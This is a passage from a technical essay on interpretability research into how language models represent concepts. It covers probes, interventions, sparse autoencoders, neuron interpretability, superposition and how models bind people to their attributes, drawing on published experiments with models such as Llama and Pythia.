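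Such covariances can arise by chance alone. If a direction is unrelated to the property, their covariance in a sample of n examples is typically about σ_v σ_f / √n, where σ_v is the standard deviation of the coordinate along that direction and σ_f is that of the property. The unpenalised weight is then about σ_f / (σ_v √n), which grows without limit as σ_v approaches zero.

Suppose there are 8,000 examples and σ_f is 1. A direction that the network uses has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, so its weight is 0.25. An irrelevant direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a chance covariance of only about 0.00011, but its variance is 0.0001, so its weight is about 1.1. Setting λ to 10,000 adds λ/n = 1.25 to each variance, which reduces the two weights to 0.19 and 0.00009.

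Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, using the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. The prompt gave a name followed by "was born in 19", so the model's next token was the decade digit. They fitted probes to the layer 8 vector at the end of the name, then replaced the component along each probe's direction with the same component from another person, the source. The intervention loss is the average squared difference, in decades, between the model's average prediction after the swap and the source's real decade.

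Their other test used a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each state, so the researchers could calculate the correct output for any change to those probabilities.

| Network | Method | Probe error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
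| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| | Alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |
| Small transformer | Unpenalised probe | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | Alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |

In Llama, the unpenalised probe predicted birth years best, but intervening along its direction gave a loss of 13.7, the same as making no change. That loss corresponds to a typical error of 3.7 decades, which fell to 2.7 with the ridge probe and 2.5 with alignment search. The unpenalised probe had spread its weight over many quiet directions. To check whether some combination of these might still matter, Emneby and colleagues ran alignment search on the 100 with the most weight and found no direction that changed the output.

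Testing the unpenalised probe on new people would have given a warning, since its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 while the ridge probe's barely changed. A similar test would not have helped in the small transformer, where the unpenalised probe was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe even on sequences left out of the fitting. Swaps along its directions still had almost no effect. Sampling noise cannot explain this, because the main analysis used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Some quiet directions evidently do correlate with the property even though the network makes little use of them, and the formula inflates their weights in the same way.

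The best ridge probe put little weight on the highest-variance direction in Llama, which had a variance of 25,570, so the ridge penalty does not simply favour the directions that vary most. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, which is why a heavy penalty brought the ridge probe close to the difference of means in the earlier example. But the intervention loss fell and then rose again as λ increased, so an intermediate penalty worked best.

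The researchers chose λ by its intervention loss, so the ridge probe used some causal data, though only to choose among about a dozen candidates. Even the best swaps left about half the original loss in Llama. The theory covers probes for continuous quantities, but most probes are logistic. Still, the finding gives a practical reason to penalise large weights and to choose the penalty by intervening, since the most accurate probe may be the least useful for editing.

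### When the map does the work

Alignment search has the opposite weakness, because it can find an algorithm that the network does not use. Rotations are linear, but the definition of a match between network and algorithm does not require a linear transformation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if researchers are allowed to transform the activations in any reversible way before the swap, they can match almost any network to almost any algorithm for the same task.

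The proof assumes that the network solves the task, different inputs produce different activations, every output is reachable from every layer, the set of possible inputs is countable, and the network has enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. Because each activation identifies its input, the transformation can label it with the value the algorithm would compute for that input. After the swap, it can map the result to any activation that leads to the required output. The transformation therefore carries out the algorithm itself, using the network only as a source of distinguishable activations.

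Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. They used flexible non-linear maps on language models that had to complete sentences like "Ann and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to". The algorithm's intermediate value was the order in which the names appeared. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which could not do the task. On the task of comparing two pairs, they exceeded 80% in a random network. In the trained network, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the first. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps, so the results no longer showed where the network computes the values.

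One reply is to allow only linear maps. In Pythia-410M, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a large non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model using a non-linear code for such a value, although small recurrent networks do use them. But restricting the map assumes part of what the experiment is meant to find out. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear codes but say they cannot justify this preference formally.

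A better reply is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues tested maps on names that were not in the data used to fit them, the maps could no longer match the random model to the algorithm. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one reasonably well. This test does not assume that the code is linear, and maps that have only memorised the inputs do badly on it.

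Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe how a map can combine a direction that the network does not use for a task with one that changes its output. Suppose the first number in an activation records gender, which has no effect on the verb, and the verb is plural when the second number is positive. "The man" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1), so both take a singular verb. Replacing the component of "the man" along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) with that of "the woman" adds (2, 2) and produces (0, 1). The verb becomes plural, which makes it look as if the network uses gender to choose the verb.

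The researchers found such a link in Pythia-1B using a map slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also found one in Llama-3.1-8B for a more plausible algorithm, in which the model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. The swaps worked, but deleting the two dimensions they used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. By Jiang's argument, this small drop is weak evidence that the model does not use those dimensions, because the information may survive elsewhere. The geometry is more convincing evidence, because the direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the corresponding directions could be aligned.

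Researchers disagree somewhat about how much such cases matter. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a similar illusion that used a normally inactive direction in the network, and Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention can involve unused directions without being misleading. Even a faithful match may not be unique, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several algorithms can fit the same network.

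### Editing one part of a sentence

Swapping birth years shows that a model uses a representation of the year, but not that this representation is part of a larger structure. To show that a network has sentence structure, researchers need to edit one part and leave the others intact. The earlier edit that turned the tensor product for "cats chase dogs" into "cats chase cats" is an interchange intervention if the new object comes from "dogs chase cats". If the network uses this structure, its answer to who is being chased should change from "dogs" to "cats", and its answer to who is chasing should still be "cats". Neither original sentence gives both answers, so the network cannot get both right by treating the edited activation as a copy of one of them.

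Such an experiment has to measure both the intended change and any side effects, because replacing the whole sentence would also produce the intended change. It should also test words that were not used to find the dimensions, since a map could otherwise memorise a separate edit for each word. Erasure is less suitable here because removing all information about the subject does not show whether one subject can be swapped for another.

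The network that compared two pairs meets part of this standard, because Geiger and colleagues could change its answer for one pair without changing its answer for the other. But they found separate dimensions for the two answers and did not test whether "match" has the same code in both. In a sentence-like representation, "cats" would need to have the same code whether it is the subject or the object. Later sections describe experiments closer to the sentence case, such as swapping which attributes are bound to which people and editing single role-filler pairs in the language model GPT-OSS.

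## Testing whether concepts are separate parts

A sentence-like representation needs parts to combine, just as a grammar needs words. The methods described so far can show that a network encodes one chosen property and uses it. A stronger claim is that the network composes its activations from a set of such properties, each encoded the same way wherever it appears. Most research on that claim starts from the linear representation hypothesis.

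### Some concepts or all of them

In 2024, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished two versions of the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. The weak version is that a network represents some of its concepts this way. The strong version is that it represents all of them this way, or nearly all in a looser form. Lee and colleagues adopt this distinction.

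Many examples support the weak version, including the sentiment of film reviews and the gender and number of nouns. But they don't establish a general law. Lee and colleagues describe word vectors that completed 75% of one set of analogies (such as "man is to king as woman is to what?") but under 30% of a larger set. Two language models, GPT-J and OLMo-7B, had linear codes for relations between words that often occur together, such as countries and their capitals, but researchers found none for companies and their chief executives. Such failures don't refute the weak version, because it covers only some concepts.

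The strong version is easier to refute and matters more here, because a catalogue of directions is complete only if the network represents nothing in another way. Smith gave several reasons to doubt the strong version. There may be no fixed set of simple concepts, since a network could have one direction for dogs, one for each breed, or both. Some directions might hold working values that mean nothing outside the computation, like the counter in a program that repeats a step ten times.

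Smith's deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know things without representing them anywhere. A chess player may have an inner representation of the board, but something still has to pick a move. If picking a move required another representation, such as a stored rule about knights, the player would need something to apply that rule, and so on. At some point, a mechanism must act in accordance with a rule without representing it.

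If Dennett is right, a list of directions cannot include everything a network has learned. This objection applies less to the language of thought, because Fodor and Pylyshyn never required thinkers to store the rules they follow. A network could still have explicit, reusable codes for the board and its pieces.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

If every concept needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a layer of 4,000 units could hold only 4,000 concepts. Superposition avoids this limit by letting the directions overlap. In the earlier example, the direction for night lay between those for animal and water, and no linear probe could read it reliably. Spacing the three evenly around a circle works much better. Let animal be (1, 0), water (−0.5, 0.87) and night (−0.5, −0.87), so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. To read a concept, we take the dot product of the activation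 with its direction:

| Concepts present | Activation | Animal | Water | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Animal | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Animal and water | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.25 gives the right answers for seven of the eight possible combinations. It fails only when all three concepts occur together, because their directions then cancel out. If the concepts occur independently, this happens in one input in eight when each occurs in half of all inputs, and in one in a million when each occurs in 1%.

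Larger layers can represent far more concepts with little interference. In a layer of d units, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 1/√d, so k other active concepts together disturb a reading by about √(k/d). With 4,096 units and 100 other active concepts, the disturbance is about 0.16, compared with the 1 that a concept adds to its own reading. The disturbance grows as more concepts become active, which is the kind of error that limitivists expect.

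Superposition makes single units hard to interpret because each one contributes to several concepts. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that polysemanticity and superposition are distinct. Suppose a network with two units uses (0.6, 0.8) for cats and (0.8, −0.6) for cars. Both units respond to both concepts, but there is no superposition because the directions are perpendicular and the network has no more concepts than units.

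### Finding the parts without labels

A probe can only find a concept that a researcher has already thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It is a small network that turns an activation a into a long list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = max(0, Wa + b)

a ≈ Df + c

Each column of D is a direction of length 1, and the matching number in f, called a latent, is the amount of that direction in the activation. There are usually many more latents than units. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents. The penalty encourages rebuilding each activation from few directions.

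In the example above, an input containing only water gives the vector (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder whose directions ran along the two axes would represent it as 0.5 of one direction and 0.87 of another, a total of 1.37. With a direction for water, the total is 1. If most inputs contain only one of the three concepts, training should therefore converge to the original three directions.

The method has found many recognisable concepts in real networks. Lee and colleagues mention words beginning with "w" in the small model Pythia-70M and the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Raising the bridge latent steered the model's text towards the bridge, so this direction at least affects the output.

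However, the penalty can also hide the parts. Smith imagined a network that represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. If an autoencoder uses one latent for red and another for circle, the penalty for a red circle is 2. If it uses a single latent for red circles, the penalty is about 1.41, because the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length √2. An autoencoder with enough latents can therefore lower the penalty by learning all nine combinations instead of the six parts, and in the extreme case it could give every input its own latent. Finding a latent for red circles does not prove that the network lacks separate codes for red and for circles.

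Random networks are a problem here, as they were for probes. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) acknowledges that some latents clearly come from what a model has learned, but reports that the usual summary scores often fail to identify them.

If latents are a network's own concepts, a probe that reads them should do better than one that reads raw activations, especially when the data are poor. In 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in four difficult conditions: few labelled examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test inputs of a different kind from the training inputs. Probes on sparse autoencoder latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a combination of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Simple baselines also did about as well as autoencoders at exposing accidental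 cues and badly made datasets, a use that had seemed promising. *Methodological disaster zone* also cites AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, where sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines.

These results count more against the tool than against the hypothesis that concepts are directions. A plain linear probe also reads a direction, so its success isn't evidence against that hypothesis. But the results do weaken the case for treating a list of latents as the set of concepts the network itself uses.

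### One job per neuron?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single units seemed unreadable. Late in 2026, several groups argued that this had been a mistake, at least for neurons, the hidden units of a transformer's MLPs. Each transformer layer first updates a token's vector with information from other tokens, then updates it again using an MLP, a small network that works on that token alone. Each neuron computes one number from the token's vector, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the token's vector. Researchers call the running total that passes from layer to layer the residual stream.

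The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the early image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition became the standard explanation for such neurons. Cammarata helped establish that explanation but rejected it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), attributing these neurons instead to problems in the network's architecture, made worse by weak tools. When Cammarata improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

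Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that takes both positive and negative values has two.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many of the apparent mixtures seem to have developed from a single job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata offers the 90% only as a rough guide, because it depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

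In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more quantitative tests on neurons. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small subnetworks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

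In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds the token "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This measure differs from Cammarata's, because a neuron could add one concept at a time and still add different concepts on different occasions.

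Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons gave as sparse a description of a model as autoencoders did. Neurons are also part of the network itself, so nobody has to train a second model to find them.

Sceptics dispute how much this work explains. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. The same article reports that Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. That may be right, but people who look hard for a common theme will often find one. Predicting when a neuron will fire, as Tigges and colleagues did,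 is a better test than finding a plausible explanation for past firings.

The evidence on sparsity is less clear in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining a single prediction in terms of neurons therefore means describing more of them in larger models, even if each one is easy to describe.

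Researchers may disagree partly because they are looking at different vectors. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, but not among the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, most neurons could have one function even though each number in the residual stream helps represent many concepts.

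This dispute is about whether the code is local or distributed. A local code requires that each neuron help represent few unrelated items and that each item have a single unit. If Cammarata is right, the first requirement is met, but the second seems not to be met for facts. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons mostly stand for related concepts. Either kind of code could be sentence-like, as the row of lamp panels and the computer's memory showed. For example, a neuron that detects only dogs doesn't show whether the dogs are chasing or fleeing.

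### Circles and shells

A single concept stored in another form would refute the strictest version of the strong hypothesis. The best-known candidate is the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier, which Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 small and Mistral-7B. Lee and colleagues report that these models also arrange the months in a circle.

Suppose a network represents Monday as the point (1, 0) and each following day as a point a seventh of a turn further round the circle. Moving two days forward is then the same rotation from any starting day, which would help with questions such as "what is two days after Saturday?". A linear probe can pick out Monday because Monday's vector has a dot product of 1 with the Monday direction, while the vectors for Sunday and Tuesday have 0.62. But adding the vectors for two days does not give a distinct representation of the pair. Monday plus Wednesday gives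 a vector in the same direction as Tuesday and 1.25 times as long, so a later layer would receive the same input from this sum as from a Tuesday vector scaled up by 1.25.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, treats the circles as a mild exception because they can still be read with weighted sums. On this view, the day of the week is a separable part of the activation that occupies a plane instead of a line.

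Csordás and colleagues found a more serious exception in recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence, which distinguished positions by magnitude. In a simplified version, "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs" is (0, 1), and the network adds the first word at full size and the second at a tenth of its size. "Cats dogs" becomes (1, 0.1), "dogs cats" becomes (0.1, 1), "cats cats" becomes (1.1, 0), and "dogs dogs" becomes (0, 1.1). All four points lie on a straight line, in the order "cats cats", "cats dogs", "dogs cats", "dogs dogs". The first word changes only once along this line, so a linear probe can read it. The second word alternates between "cats" and "dogs", so a linear probe can't read it, because it applies a single threshold to a weighted sum.

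The network could still recover the second word by identifying the first, subtracting it and magnifying what is left. Each word keeps its own direction, so this code has reusable parts even though a linear probe misses one of them. The result is evidence against the strong hypothesis, but not against the idea that concepts are separate parts. Hewitt adds that such networks are not obviously similar to large language models.

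Researchers have since found more curved codes in transformers. Lee and colleagues list a spiral that represents the periodic table in Llama-3-70B, and Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* includes a 2025 paper on the geometric structure behind a counting task.

Hewitt also tested two rules that Chris Olah of Anthropic had drawn from the hypothesis. The first is that the length of a concept's vector represents the concept's intensity. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, one of them writing with negative sentiment, depending only on how strongly the vector was added to the activation. The second rule is that a network represents several concepts together by adding their vectors. Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

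One objection is that training can find artificial vectors that the network never produces by itself. Hewitt replies that other ways of choosing vectors, such as differences of means and sparse autoencoders, are no more natural, and invites critics to define the difference between natural and artificial vectors. This reply is fair for steering, because anyone who adds a vector to an activation needs to know how the later layers will treat it. The objection still partly applies to the question of what networks store, because a network could build its ordinary activations by adding concepts and still respond erratically to sums that it never produces. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, and argues only against relying on linearity.

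### Why linear codes are so common

Linear methods often succeed, even if networks can encode concepts nonlinearly. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* offers an explanation based on how the parts of a transformer communicate. Suppose a later part of the network reads a concept by taking the dot product of the activation with a vector w. Two activations with the same dot product can differ only in directions perpendicular to w, so everything that part can use about the concept lies along w, whatever else the sentence is about. The final layer of a language model reads the residual stream this way, as do the steps in which attention copies information from one token to another.

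Having a limited number of dimensions should also lead a network to build its representations from shared parts. A language model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so the tokens cannot all have perpendicular directions. The paper argues that the best solution is to build each token's output vector from a smaller set of directions that many tokens share. This would give the network reusable concepts without anyone designing them.

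The first argument assumes much of its conclusion because it covers only concepts that a weighted sum can recover. It shows that a component that reads concepts through a weighted sum needs a linear code. But an MLP is not limited to weighted sums, so the argument does not rule out codes like the one Csordás and colleagues describe.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, where counting returns to 0 after 96, as on a clock. They replaced the usual linear output with a non-linear one. In one run, the network was about 95% accurate, but a linear probe on the same activations was only about 20% accurate. In other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in all of those runs and in no others. These results indicate that a network with a non-linear output doesn't need a linear code, but they are weaker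 evidence that a linear output forces the network to have one.

If a concept is a reusable part with one direction in every context, the vector for the word "France" should point roughly the same way as the vector for "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Researchers tested this in the attention heads of Llama-3-8B, which carry information between tokens. In 91.5% of the heads, the vectors for country names were on average more similar to those for descriptions of the right country than to those for descriptions of other countries. The figure was 97.6% for animals and 86% for cartoon characters. This is what we would expect if the name and the description share a part, although being closer to the right description than to the wrong ones is a modest requirement.

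### A bag of words

Even if researchers could turn any activation into a reliable list of the concepts active in it, the list would be the same for "cats chase dogs" as for "dogs chase cats". Computational linguists call such a list a bag of words, because it records which words a text contains but not how they are arranged. Of the six marks of a language of thought, the list could have discrete constituents and perhaps abstract content, but it would have no roles for the constituents to fill.

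Adding separate entries for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object to the list would distinguish the two sentences, but this is the "John-as-lover" proposal that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected. If the network has syntax, the code for cats-as-subject must share one component with the code for cats-as-object and another with the code for dogs-as-subject. A list of active concepts does not show whether the codes share these components.

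## Testing whether the network records who did what to whom

Suppose a language model is given the text "Greg is a nurse. Ana is a physicist." and then has to output Ana's job. The activations must encode which person has which job, because this Greg and this Ana were not in the training data and so the weights can't supply it. A list of active concepts would not include this pairing of people with jobs.

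A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token, so it could record that two tokens are paired by adding matching tags to their vectors.

### Swapping tags between people

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked for such tags in LLaMA-30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters. Their texts had one sentence per person, such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", and their questions asked which city someone lives in. If the model uses tags, the vectors for the k-th person and the k-th country should be

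person vector = f(name) + b(k)

country vector = g(country) + c(k)

Here f and g encode the words themselves, and b(k) and c(k) are the matching tags for pair k. The tags depend only on k, whatever the name and the country are. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in three steps:

1. They ran the model on two texts with different people and countries and copied the first country's vectors from one text into the other, leaving all other vectors unchanged. The model then paired Alice with the new country, and its answer for Bob stayed the same.
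2. They altered the position information so that the two people's vectors seemed to change places. The answers hardly changed, so the model was not simply choosing the nearest country.
3. They averaged the vectors of the second country over 500 samples and subtracted the average for the first. The countries varied at random, so their own codes should cancel, leaving the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap the tags without changing the countries.

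The table shows how often the model's answers still matched the original text after the third step:

| Change | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most convincing evidence that the model compares tags, because the two swaps cancelled out. If the swaps had merely damaged the vectors, two should have done more harm than one.

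The tags also work partly across tasks. In texts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between tags with differences measured on other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with the task's own tags, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes and 47% with tags from short biographies. Guessing would give 33%. The swaps worked better in larger models. However, the model solved one question-answering task without these tags.

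Adding tags is enough to record who has which job only because each token keeps its own vector. The four tagged vectors are Greg + t₁, nurse + t₁, Ana + t₂ and physicist + t₂. Their sum would be the same if Greg were the physicist and Ana the nurse, so a researcher who adds or averages the tokens' vectors will lose the pairing, even if the model has recorded it perfectly.

### Tags that count

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied what the tags consist of, using texts that put seven objects in seven boxes, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". They calculated the principal components of the vectors for the box's letter in the question. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the first component followed the order in which the text mentioned the boxes.

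Moving Box Z's vector along this direction changed the answer. One step turned "coffee" into "stone", and two steps turned it into "map", the third object. A third step left the answer at "map", and a fourth changed it to "string", skipping the coat. The order code is evidently a continuous scale that the model divides into ranges, so a step of fixed size can stay within a range or jump over one.

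The direction encodes order of mention, not distance from the start of the text. When the researchers put filler such as "I see that" before the first box, every later token moved along, but the values on this direction had almost no correlation with the length of the filler. Another test weakens the case that the direction encodes binding. The order code was nearly as strong in texts that mentioned coffee and Box Z without putting one in the other. The code marks both as coming first, which works well for finding the contents of a box when every clause introduces one box and one object, but it does not record that the coffee is in the box.

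### Three ways to find an answer

Most of these experiments used short lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended them to 20 groups of items and designed pairs of texts for which different methods of finding the answer lead to different words. Here is a short example:

| Text | Who loves what, in order | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann: ale; Joe: jam; Pete: pie; Tim: tea | What does Tim love? |
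| Source | Joe: ale; Ann: pie; Pete: jam; Tim: tea | What does Ann love? |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the vector of the question's last token from the source into the base, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. If the vector encodes a place in the list, the model should answer "jam", because Ann comes second in the source and jam is second in the base. If it encodes the name Ann, the answer should be "ale". If it encodes a pointer to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie". They call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. An answer of "tea" would mean that the copied vector had no effect.

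A transformer needs something like the reflexive mechanism to answer questions such as "Who loves tea?". The transformer computes each token's vector from only that token and earlier ones, so in "Tim loves tea" the vector for "Tim" cannot contain information about tea. The model therefore can't find Tim by searching for a name marked with "tea". Instead, it can first find "tea", whose vector can contain a pointer back to Tim because "tea" comes later in the sentence.

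In the example above, copying a pointer to "pie" and copying the answer "pie" would give the same result. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a source whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the base. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector at the usual layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. The earlier vector must have held a pointer that had nothing to point at in the base.

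All nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, mixed the three mechanisms. In Gemma-2-2B, position controlled the answer for groups at the start and end of a list of 20 groups, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many other answers came from groups near the position copied in. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) found the same weakness in the middle of the list in the same model. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for this weakness, and their relative importance depended on whether the answer came late or early in its group.

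Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the mixture in a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on position p, and its width σ changes with p. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The group that contains the name is l, and the group that contains the target of the pointer is r. This formula's predictions matched the model's answer probabilities with an average score of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone, with no spread, scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 from assuming every group is equally likely.

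When the researchers added up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise, especially in the first half of the list. This could explain why language models often overlook facts in the middle of long texts. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) offers some independent support for the mixture of mechanisms. It recovers separate subspaces for the order and lexical mechanisms from attention's comparisons between tokens.

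### A grid of people and relations

One tag per pair is not enough when a text gives several facts about each person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They numbered the people and the relations in order of introduction, so Berlin has the address (2, 2). A linear model using two to five directions could predict both numbers almost perfectly from the vectors for the city names in a middle layer of Llama-3-8B. On a plot of the two main directions, the vectors form a grid with people along one axis and relations along the other.

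To test whether the model uses the grid, the researchers asked it analogy questions such as "If Sean goes with Perm, what goes with Jose?" The model has to take the relation from the example and the person from the name. Shifting the example's city along the relation axis made "Berlin" less likely and the city at the shifted address more likely. The researchers also moved the vector for "Berlin" around the grid and found that the model favoured "Berlin" most when the vector was in its own cell. Shifting the vectors in random directions had little effect.

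This is closer to sentence structure than a single tag is. Perm and Berlin share a coordinate for "lives in", and Austin and Berlin share a coordinate for Jose, so the person and the relation can vary separately. The relation axis also reflects meaning to some extent, because similar relations, such as hating a job and disliking one, lie close together.

It is less certain that the grid generalizes. Directions fitted to one topic predicted addresses in another much better after the researchers shifted the vectors by the average difference between the topics. But they calculated that difference from examples with the same address in both topics, which would be expected to produce some improvement. They found the signal in real documents only when the text resembled the examples used to fit the directions.

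### When either one could be the agent

A model can tell that Jose lives in Berlin without recording roles, because a city can't live in a person. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) used sentences in which either person could plausibly be the one acting. They compared "the lawyer saved the author" with the passive "the author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning, and with "the author saved the lawyer", which reverses the roles. The experiment used 94 such sentences and four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

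People's similarity ratings reflected who did the saving. The models' sentence vectors mainly reflected grammar, so the active sentence was closer to the same sentence with the roles swapped than to its own passive version. Denning and colleagues also found little sign of the roles in any subset of units. However, some attention heads reliably distinguished the two roles in both active and passive sentences.

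The information may be present despite the similarity result, because a difference that matters to meaning may take up only a small part of a vector. It also matters that they mostly used one vector for the whole sentence, usually the full stop's. Averaging all the tokens gave similar results, but if a model marks "lawyer" as agent and "author" as patient by adding tags, the average will be the same when the roles are reversed. The attention-head results suggest that the models track roles while passing information between words, without summarising them strongly at the end. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports something similar for boxes whose contents change. Probes on the last token of Llama-3.1-70B did not consistently recover the contents of every box.

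### Assembling propositions

If the pairing is spread over several tokens, a probe that reads it has to combine several vectors. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built such a probe for Tulu-2-13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Each text described two people, giving each a country, a job and a favourite food, six facts in all. The procedure has three parts:

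1. Concept probes go through the tokens and look for 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 jobs. Each concept has a difference-of-means direction. The probe for jobs, for example, picks the job with the largest dot product, or none if every dot product is below a threshold.
2. A similarity measure estimates how strongly the model binds any two tokens.
3. For each country, job or food, the procedure picks the name with the highest similarity. If "nurse" matches "Greg", it outputs nurse(Greg), or in the paper's notation WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

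The similarity measure is the difficult part. The researchers first moved the tags of two pairs to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then added a small vector x to the first person and y to the first country, and subtracted the same vectors from the second pair. Let F(x, y) be the average probability of the correct answer. It starts at 0.5 and rises if the model treats x and y as matching tags. The matrix of second derivatives

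H = ∂²F / ∂x∂y

therefore shows which directions the model matches with which. The 50 most important directions, out of 5,120, form the binding subspace. If U contains these directions and S their strengths, the similarity of tokens with vectors z₁ and z₂ is

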